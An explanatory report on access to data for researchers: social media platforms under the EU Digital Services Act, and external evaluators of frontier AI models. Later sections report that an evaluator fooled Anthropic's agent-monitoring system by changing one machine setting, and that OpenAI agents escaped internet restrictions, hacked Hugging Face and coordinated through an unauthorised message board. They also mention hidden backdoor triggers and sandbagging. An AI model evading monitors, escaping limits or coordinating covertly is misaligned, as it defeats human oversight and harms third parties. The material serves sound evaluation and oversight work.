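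Twitter restricted researchers' access by charging for it. Academics with approved projects had been able to collect 10 million tweets a month for free, but the company, now called X, ended this in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The new prices started at $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, and a later tier offered a million tweets a month for $5,000. *Wired* reported that the cheapest package for large organisations cost about $42,000 a month for 50 million. A team that had collected 10 million tweets a month now had to choose between a tenth as many for $60,000 a year and the larger package for about $500,000 a year. Elon Musk justified the change by saying that scammers and bots were abusing the free API, but the charges also applied to universities.

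Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and to track how pages grew. Ortutay (2024) reports in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that many of them protested. Meta had long complained that CrowdTangle's data could be incomplete or misleading, according to Nieman Lab. The complaint had some merit, because CrowdTangle counted likes, comments and shares but not how many people had seen a post. Meta's *CrowdTangle* notice directs researchers to a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which Meta describes as designed to meet new data-sharing regulations.

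Fewer people could use the replacement library. Applicants had to belong to a university or a nonprofit whose main work includes research, and the library covered personal Facebook profiles only if they were verified or had at least 25,000 followers, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) calls the library "virtually useless to journalists" because of its rules.

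### What the official data left out

TikTok opened a research API in 2023. For *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), researchers made enough requests to receive up to 72,000 videos for each month they studied. The API never returned more than 65% of them, and the researchers ended up with 577,517 videos instead of more than a million. According to TikTok's documentation, private and deleted videos count towards the quota but don't appear in the results. That could explain the shortfall, but the researchers couldn't check it, and they suspected that an internal error had caused one gap, in the videos from 2018.

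Part of the problem was on TikTok's side. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes an audit which found that the API omitted some videos that were still public on the platform and gave inaccurate figures for others. TikTok appears to have fixed this in September 2024, after researchers studying that year's European elections ran into it. Researchers who had published before then couldn't be sure their results were still valid.

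Facebook supplied faulty data to Social Science One, a project it had set up with academics in 2018 to study how people share links. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had just published. Facebook then told researchers that it had left out about half of its US users, the ones who hadn't engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. It apologised and blamed a technical error. Researchers who used the US data had unknowingly studied only Facebook's more politically engaged American users.

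Another dispute concerned an experiment that Meta staff and outside academics ran together during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that people whose feeds showed posts in chronological order saw more material from untrustworthy sources than people whose feeds were ranked by Facebook's algorithm. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in the same journal in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed the algorithm after the election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. They showed that these emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feeds, so the result might not apply to the algorithm in normal times. A reader who didn't know about the change could easily conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

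Facebook had announced measures of this kind in November 2020, but outsiders could not rerun the experiment with the normal algorithm. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but described its independence as "by permission" of Meta.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a more direct way to measure what official access leaves out. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, their team ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok and recorded every post the platforms recommended, along with all the data attached to it. They then requested the same posts through the research APIs.

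| Limit | Effect on the data |
|---|---|
| Minimum number of followers on Instagram | Excluded 49% of the posts that the accounts had seen |
| Delay of up to four days before posts become available | Excluded Stories and live streams, which disappear after 24 hours |
| Removal of posts from TikTok | Between 17.7% and 23.3% became unavailable within weeks, and about twice that share of political posts |
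| Fields supplied with an Instagram post | 100 of the 236 that a browser receives |
| 1,000 requests a week to Meta's library | Comments on a handful of viral posts could use up the whole allowance |

Most of the missing fields showed what the platform did, such as whether it had labelled a post or reduced its reach. TikTok's research API omits even more. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites a July 2023 comparison in which the API returned 32 fields, TikTok's website 186 and its Android app 845.

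These gaps bias the data as well as shrinking it. Suppose users saw 1,000 political posts, 100 of which broke the platform's rules, and the platform then removed 80 of those 100. A researcher who collects the posts a month later gets 920, including 20 that broke the rules. The researcher would estimate that about 2% of the posts users saw broke the rules, when the true figure was 10%. An evaluator who drops the tasks a model refused from a hacking test makes the same kind of error.

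### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. Its Article 40 gives researchers two routes to their data. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator, explains that researchers ask the company itself for publicly accessible data. For anything else, a national regulator has to vet them first. The vetted route opened on 28 October 2025, and European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out most of the procedure:

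1. The researcher chooses the data. Each company must publish a catalogue, but researchers can also ask for data that aren't in it. Examples include records of what individual users saw, the results of trials of new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems.
2. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base (Ireland for Meta, TikTok and X) or to the one in their own country. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests in the project, disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They also have to explain why they need the data and how they will protect them.
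3. The regulator in the company's country decides within 80 working days, or later if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with a deadline and conditions. For sensitive data, it can make the researcher work in a secure environment that logs all access, without receiving a copy.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that supplying them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial interests can be a reason to tighten the conditions but not an automatic reason to refuse.
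5. The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days. A company that disagrees can ask for mediation, which it has to pay for and the regulator can decline. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, though the company can go to court.
6. The company provides the data with the documentation needed to understand them, including logs of changes. It can't add its own rules on deletion or ban standard analysis software unless the regulator's request includes such limits.

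Researchers outside the EU can qualify for data access as long as they study risks within the EU, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

A request that went through every stage, including mediation, could take nearly eight months even without an extension. The first applicants found even the early stages difficult. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the route opened and was refused on 19 February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven points, including proof of the team's status, independence and data security. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience can't fully explain the refusal.

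Regulators may soon have many more applications to assess. Of 116 researchers the Irish regulator surveyed, 103 planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests in total, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. In May 2026, regulators met the companies to prepare for the first reasoned requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). By September, at least one organisation, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, had access and was using it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

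### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The European Commission enforces these rules against the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act against a very large platform. Bekavac and Palmieri attribute €40 million of this to violations of the researcher access rules. X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set low limits on the volume and duration of access, and used its terms to forbid researchers from collecting public data themselves.

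X argued that confidentiality justified some of its restrictions. The argument was weak, because X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X will give eligible researchers free access, process their applications faster and remove the ban on scraping (automated collection of public pages) from its terms for them. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, and says it then clarified several points. X must also undergo an external audit, but Bekavac and Palmieri worry that the auditor may only check that X has an application form and a fee waiver. They would rather have the auditor compare what the API returns with what users see. X hasn't promised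 to stop blocking scrapers by technical means.

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan. By then, researchers will have waited more than three years for a remedy.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are further behind. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that both had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. TikTok responded that easing its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law. Meta settled another part of its case on 30 November 2026 with commitments on how users report illegal posts and appeal against removals. *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the findings on Meta's researcher access remain unresolved. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* showed no final decision on TikTok's researcher access as of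 6 November.

The UK has no working equivalent. In September 2026, an expert taskforce there concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

AI evaluators face many of the same practical obstacles as social media researchers. A spending cap can end a test of a model, just as X's prices ended many studies of tweets, and limits on tokens per minute resemble Meta's weekly limit on requests. Testing a model's hacking ability can get an evaluator's account suspended, much as the browser extension did for the NYU team, and some researchers want legal protection for AI evaluators for this reason. Evaluators who read a summary of a model's reasoning can't see what is missing, and users of Facebook's link data had a similar problem.

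The 2020 election dispute is a warning that an evaluator can run a careful test and still misread the result if the provider changes the model, its classifiers or its default settings partway through. Evaluators with a contract should therefore ask for a dated list of every change the provider made during the test. EU regulators can already require platforms to supply change logs to vetted researchers.

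X's failed confidentiality argument also resembles one that AI providers might make, that access to models with weaker safeguards is too dangerous for any outsider. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't credibly claim this, because they already give such access to verified security organisations. They could still object that a particular evaluator's computers aren't secure enough, but the evaluator could improve its security.

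It is harder to check what official access leaves out with AI models than with social media platforms. Bekavac and Palmieri could tell what was missing from the research APIs because the platforms showed users the full posts. No user of Claude or ChatGPT sees the model without its safeguards or the output probabilities that the provider withholds, so researchers can't use test accounts to collect them.

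Privacy is a smaller obstacle for AI evaluators than for social media researchers, because evaluators can test a model with invented tasks that require no personal data. A data set of social media posts may contain the names, opinions and friendships of millions of people who never agreed to take part in a study.

Security is a much larger obstacle to evaluating models than to auditing platforms. A platform auditor observes what the platform has already shown people, and even a copy of a banned post adds little to what is in circulation. An evaluator eliciting a dangerous capability has to get the model to produce the behaviour, which may itself be dangerous. If a helpful-only model writes correct instructions for making a virus more infectious, someone could steal them. A thief with the evaluator's password could also ask the model for more, and would keep the answers even after the provider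 cancelled the password.

The strength of the security objection depends on the access requested. A working exploit for an invented website on an isolated machine is of little use to anyone else, but laboratory instructions are just as dangerous outside the test. Letting an evaluator set the sampling temperature adds little risk in either case. A provider that cites security should therefore have to explain the risk of the specific access an evaluator wants, as companies must under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

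Researchers will soon be able to use Article 40 to request data from an AI company. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, because its search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect vetted researchers to be able to submit requests starting in January 2027, but consider it unsettled how far the obligations extend beyond search to ordinary chat. Researchers may study risks that include threats to public security and public health, which could plausibly cover help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

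Even on a generous reading, Article 40 would give evaluators only part of what they need. They might obtain records of how often OpenAI's classifiers block harmless requests, or the results of tests the company has already run. But Article 40 covers data that a company holds, and the company can object to a request for data that don't exist, such as the answers a model would give in a test nobody has run. The law therefore probably doesn't entitle anyone to a helpful-only model or a larger token budget. The EU has separate rules for AI models themselves. A commercial testing company would also struggle to meet the independence condition, though a nonprofit such as METR might qualify.

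The procedure is also slow for this purpose. If an evaluator had applied for data about Claude Fable 5 on its release day in June 2026 and the request had gone through every stage, the answer would have come in early 2027, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. An AI version of Article 40 would need to let evaluators get approved once, in advance, and then test each new model as it appeared.

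The secure environments in the EU rules could also be adapted for AI. A provider could run a helpful-only model on a closed system, log everything the evaluator does, and let only scores and checked extracts leave. This would deal with much of the risk from stolen answers and passwords. But the provider would again control the system the evaluator uses, so someone independent would have to confirm which model was running. The system would also need enough computing power for long attempts. The EU rules already require the operator of a secure environment to show that researchers get sufficient computing power for their project.

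## Asking for more access: proposals and current arrangements

The EU's Digital Services Act can require a platform to give researchers data, but evaluators of AI models usually have to negotiate for anything beyond the public API. Researchers have worked out in some detail what access to ask for and how companies could provide it safely. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's published terms give evaluators much less access than its employees have, and both companies can remove confidential evidence from the evaluators' reports.

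### What to ask for

Each kind of access helps with a different cause of false negatives, and some expose much more than others:

| Request | What it could reveal | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | How much the default temperature lowers the score | Very little |
| Higher rate limits and free credits | Rare successes and long attacks | The provider's money and computing capacity |
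| Helpful-only model | Abilities hidden by refusals | A model that would help anyone who stole the password |
| Safety classifiers switched off | Whether blocked attempts would have succeeded | The same |
| Raw reasoning | Sandbagging and awareness of the test | Text that rivals could use for training |
| Log-probabilities | The rate of very rare outputs | Details of the model's design, such as its hidden dimension |
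| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts don't bring out | Training data and methods that remove safeguards |
| Activations and gradients | Hidden behaviour that leaves no trace in the text | Enough, in the worst case, to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Company information | Mistakes in the evaluator's own test | Trade secrets and weaknesses in the safeguards |
| More time | Results that need a better scaffold or a second run | Staff time and perhaps a later release |

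A helpful-only model may differ from the released one in more than its refusals, for example if the company made it from an earlier version. The evaluator can check by giving both models 100 harmless programming tasks. If the released model solves 80 and the helpful-only model solves 60, the helpful-only model is probably weaker in general, and its hacking score will understate what the released model could do without refusals.

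With fine-tuning access, the evaluator uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the evaluator tests the copy through the API. The weights stay on the provider's servers. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need unfiltered fine-tuning, because a provider that screens out harmful examples would reject the relevant ones. For example, an evaluator might train the copy on 200 transcripts of solved hacking tasks and test it on 100 new tasks. If the score rises, the model may have had the skill all along, or it may have learned it from the examples. This distinction matters for detecting sandbagging but matters less for judging what a thief could do with stolen weights, since the thief could train the model in the same way.

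Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. Evaluators can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns associated with deception or deliberate failure. Gradients show how the output would change if each of the model's internal values were altered slightly. Evaluators can use them to search systematically for a change that brings out a behaviour, instead of guessing at prompts.

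Information from the company can be as useful as access to the model. If a model scores 20% on an evaluator's tasks and scored 60% on similar ones when the company's own team tested it, the evaluator's scaffold is probably poor. A company can share some information of this kind at little risk. In 2025, for example, OpenAI confirmed to METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings, without handing over the results.

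Companies can more easily grant a request that includes only what the test needs. For the capture-the-flag tasks, an evaluator would do best to ask for a helpful-only model with the classifiers off, its raw reasoning, usage limits and credits that cover 1,000 long attempts, and a month of access.

### Proposals for structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep a powerful model on their own servers and let people use it through a controlled interface. The aim was to make the model useful to the public while preventing people from misusing, altering or copying it. An ordinary commercial API is a simple form of structured access, but an interface can give much more access to people the developer trusts.

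Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked researchers which kinds of access their work required. They proposed a research API with more control over sampling, the ability to fine-tune models, and tools for inspecting and changing a model's internals. A researcher would send an instruction such as "return the activations at layer 20", and the provider's servers would carry it out.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators can't give strong assurances if they see only inputs and outputs. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which prompts they think of. Suppose someone has trained a model to write malicious code whenever a request contains one particular eight-word phrase. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase could send a million requests and never trigger the behaviour. The argument applies much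 more to findings that a model is safe than to findings that it is dangerous.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, turned some of these ideas into a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to assess what the test covers. It also recommends that evaluators get system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses where relevant. But it doesn't specify what kind of access is sufficient for each test.

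### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues tried to make such requirements more concrete in January 2026. They consider access to the model, information about it and time separately, because a company may be generous with one and not the others. They divide the information into training data, the setup in which customers use the model, the company's own evaluations, and its safeguards. They then combine everything into three levels:

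| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box API, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, classifiers on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, summary of internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Sampling settings in the product, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, scaffold design |
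| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Models with significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access. This may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

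Charnock and colleagues' case for AL1 as the minimum depends partly on inference. The Code asks companies monitoring a model already on the market to give some external evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning. They argue that evaluators should get the same before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. This is reasonable, but the Code doesn't state it outright, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about what the Code requires.

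Even AL1 is well above what a customer can buy.

The evidence that AL2 is the state of the art is rather old. Charnock and colleagues cite the sampling controls researchers had in 2022 and the fine-tuning and log-probabilities OpenAI offered in 2023. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn sampling controls from their strongest models, and OpenAI has withdrawn log-probabilities too. Companies could still restore these features for a few evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". They found no case of an outside evaluator getting white-box access to a closed model.

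None of the levels sets a rate limit or a token budget. An evaluator with AL3 access but limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt would still miss attacks that take 30 million. Under the Code of Practice, companies should give evaluation teams enough computing power for long and repeated runs, so evaluators have a basis for requesting this separately from the access level.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Suppose an evaluator needs three days to adapt the scaffold, two to run the test and two to read the logs. If access lasts only five working days, it ends before the evaluator can read the logs and discover that the scaffold cut off half the replies. An evaluator with 20 days can fix the fault, run everything again and spend another week trying a better approach.

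A longer test may force the company to delay a release or supervise the evaluators for a month. The model may also change in the meantime, so evaluators should repeat a few tasks on the final version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access, such as log-probabilities, can partly make up for a shorter test. But extra information helps little if evaluators have no time to read it, and even extensive documentation would not reliably expose a hidden trigger phrase.

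### How companies could reduce the risks

Companies have good reasons to worry about theft. A key that lets an evaluator switch off safeguards or fine-tune a model would be valuable to an attacker, and stolen keys can remain valid for months. A research API reduces the damage because the provider keeps the weights and can limit each account to the functions the evaluator needs. An attacker could still use a stolen account until someone notices.

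A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, could let an evaluator run secret test questions on a company's model without either side being able to read the other's data. The enclave can also produce evidence of which program it ran. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues warn that both techniques need to become more efficient for large models, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

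On-site work needs no new technology. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, proposes safeguards that include company-owned computers, escorts and closed review rooms. Other industries already use such measures. In patent cases, for example, lawyers inspect the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take a copy away. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems.

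Working on site creates a different risk, because evaluators learn things nobody meant to show them. They may overhear a conversation about the next model, or pick up an engineering method and later use it at another company. Charnock and colleagues recommend a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. With a similar rule, an evaluator might be less likely to pass on secrets than an employee who can move directly to a rival.

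Companies also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered it to hand over its security consultant's report. A company that invites evaluators in could create similar evidence against itself, a risk that more secretive competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will largely have to bear this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. A legal duty on all companies to give evaluators access would at least remove the disadvantage to those that volunteer.

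One of their suggested remedies, an exit clause that lets a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes, would do more harm than good. If ten companies host assessments and the three with the worst results withdraw, readers will see seven fairly good reports and may conclude that the industry is safer than it is. Evaluators who accept such a clause should at least keep the right to announce that the assessment took place and that the company ended it.

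Giving evaluators more access also takes staff time, because someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and check reports for secrets. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce this work. Evaluators may have more trouble than companies finding staff, because few organisations have the necessary skills and anyone sent to one company is unavailable for other tests.

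### A safe harbour for testing without a contract

Most researchers will never get a contract with a provider, and testing an ordinary product for dangerous behaviour can break its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make a legal promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing.

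The second promise is harder to keep, since an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, and that researchers be able to appeal if a company suspends their accounts. A university team running several hundred hacking tasks would then be less likely to lose access halfway through.

The EU Code of Practice contains a limited version of this idea. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they admit after a model's release, even if those evaluators publish unwelcome findings. The promise doesn't cover people the company hasn't admitted who test the model through an ordinary account. Admitted evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure.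 The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

A safe harbour lets researchers keep testing without fear of a lawsuit, but it doesn't make the API less restrictive. They still can't see the raw reasoning or use a helpful-only model.

### First investigations inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

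METR gained wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their raw reasoning and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

The first embedded assessment, in which an evaluator works inside the company, took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one setting on the machine made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the system much less likely to check that activity. An outsider could hardly have found this through an API, because the flaw was in Anthropic's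 infrastructure, not in the model.

The second followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped the restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, to investigate.

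According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They asked how OpenAI had put together the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts. But Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

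Without the model, the investigators could read what the agents did but couldn't run experiments to test explanations. For example, they would have needed to rerun the same situation with and without the message board to find out whether it had encouraged the agents to continue. The inquiry also covered only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of events from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's version of the report gives a longer period, 26 June to 13 July, but this still excludes the aftermath.

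OpenAI's redactions were a smaller problem. METR said that, apart from redactions it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, investigators could also have a model retrained without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Hardly any outsider could afford that experiment without the company's help.

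### What the companies promised

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Then, on 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, responded on 18 September with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and for private conversations with staff. They wanted several organisations to take part, each with full control over its reports and none paid according to its findings. Under their proposal, a company could redact a report only temporarily and for specified reasons, such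 as security or privacy. The letter also asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

OpenAI published its own priorities four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports four areas and seven principles, including the principle that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model is more capable than the company has claimed.

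### What OpenAI's agreements allow

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Organisation | Subject | Published arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training, using the model's internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
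| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access, with a test of OpenAI's monitoring to follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

These projects concern how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them. None tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help make a biological weapon, so evaluators of those capabilities still depend mainly on API access. They might get a less restricted version of that access, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

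The evaluators have been open about the limits on their access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain its working conditions as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can use "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning and selected internal tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

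Access to staff is even more limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

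These restrictions matter because an employee may know which question to ask. Suppose a monitoring system was off for two weeks in August. An evaluator who reads selected logs from September would see nothing wrong, but an engineer might mention the gap in monitoring in casual conversation.

Even then, Apollo might not be able to publish what employees told it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo use information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

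Transluce also writes its own report, with two restrictions. First, OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is much broader than the list in the evaluators' letter because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Second, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above management will see the findings, but the public won't learn of a dangerous internal model from the published version.

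Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it counts for less as outside assurance.

Some former OpenAI staff consider the programme a retreat. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before OpenAI fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz is more favourable. He praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he also thinks the terms fall short of the promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite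 finding.

The terms so far clearly fall short of employee-like access, but they still allow Apollo and Transluce to report what they asked for and didn't get, which most API customers can only guess at. Readers of their reports should therefore look at the refused requests before the conclusions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's nearest equivalent with published results is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

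METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and gave 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

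An outsider could have compared the benchmark scores of released models, but could not have seen the internal evidence about what caused the scores to rise. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't see that evidence either. METR states in the report that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

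This reason is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster could help a rival. But readers still lose a lot, because they have to rely on METR's judgement where they would normally check the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have arrived at 1.3 or 3. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without these disclosures, the report would have looked much better supported than readers could verify.

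METR could also contradict the company in public. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

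A compromise would be to let a second independent group read the unredacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed. This would test whether other experts share METR's interpretation without revealing anything more to competitors. The evaluators' letter includes a similar request for several organisations and for publication of their disagreements.

### What the law requires

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance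 in another way. The promise gives evaluators a strong argument when they ask a signatory for access, but no right to be chosen.

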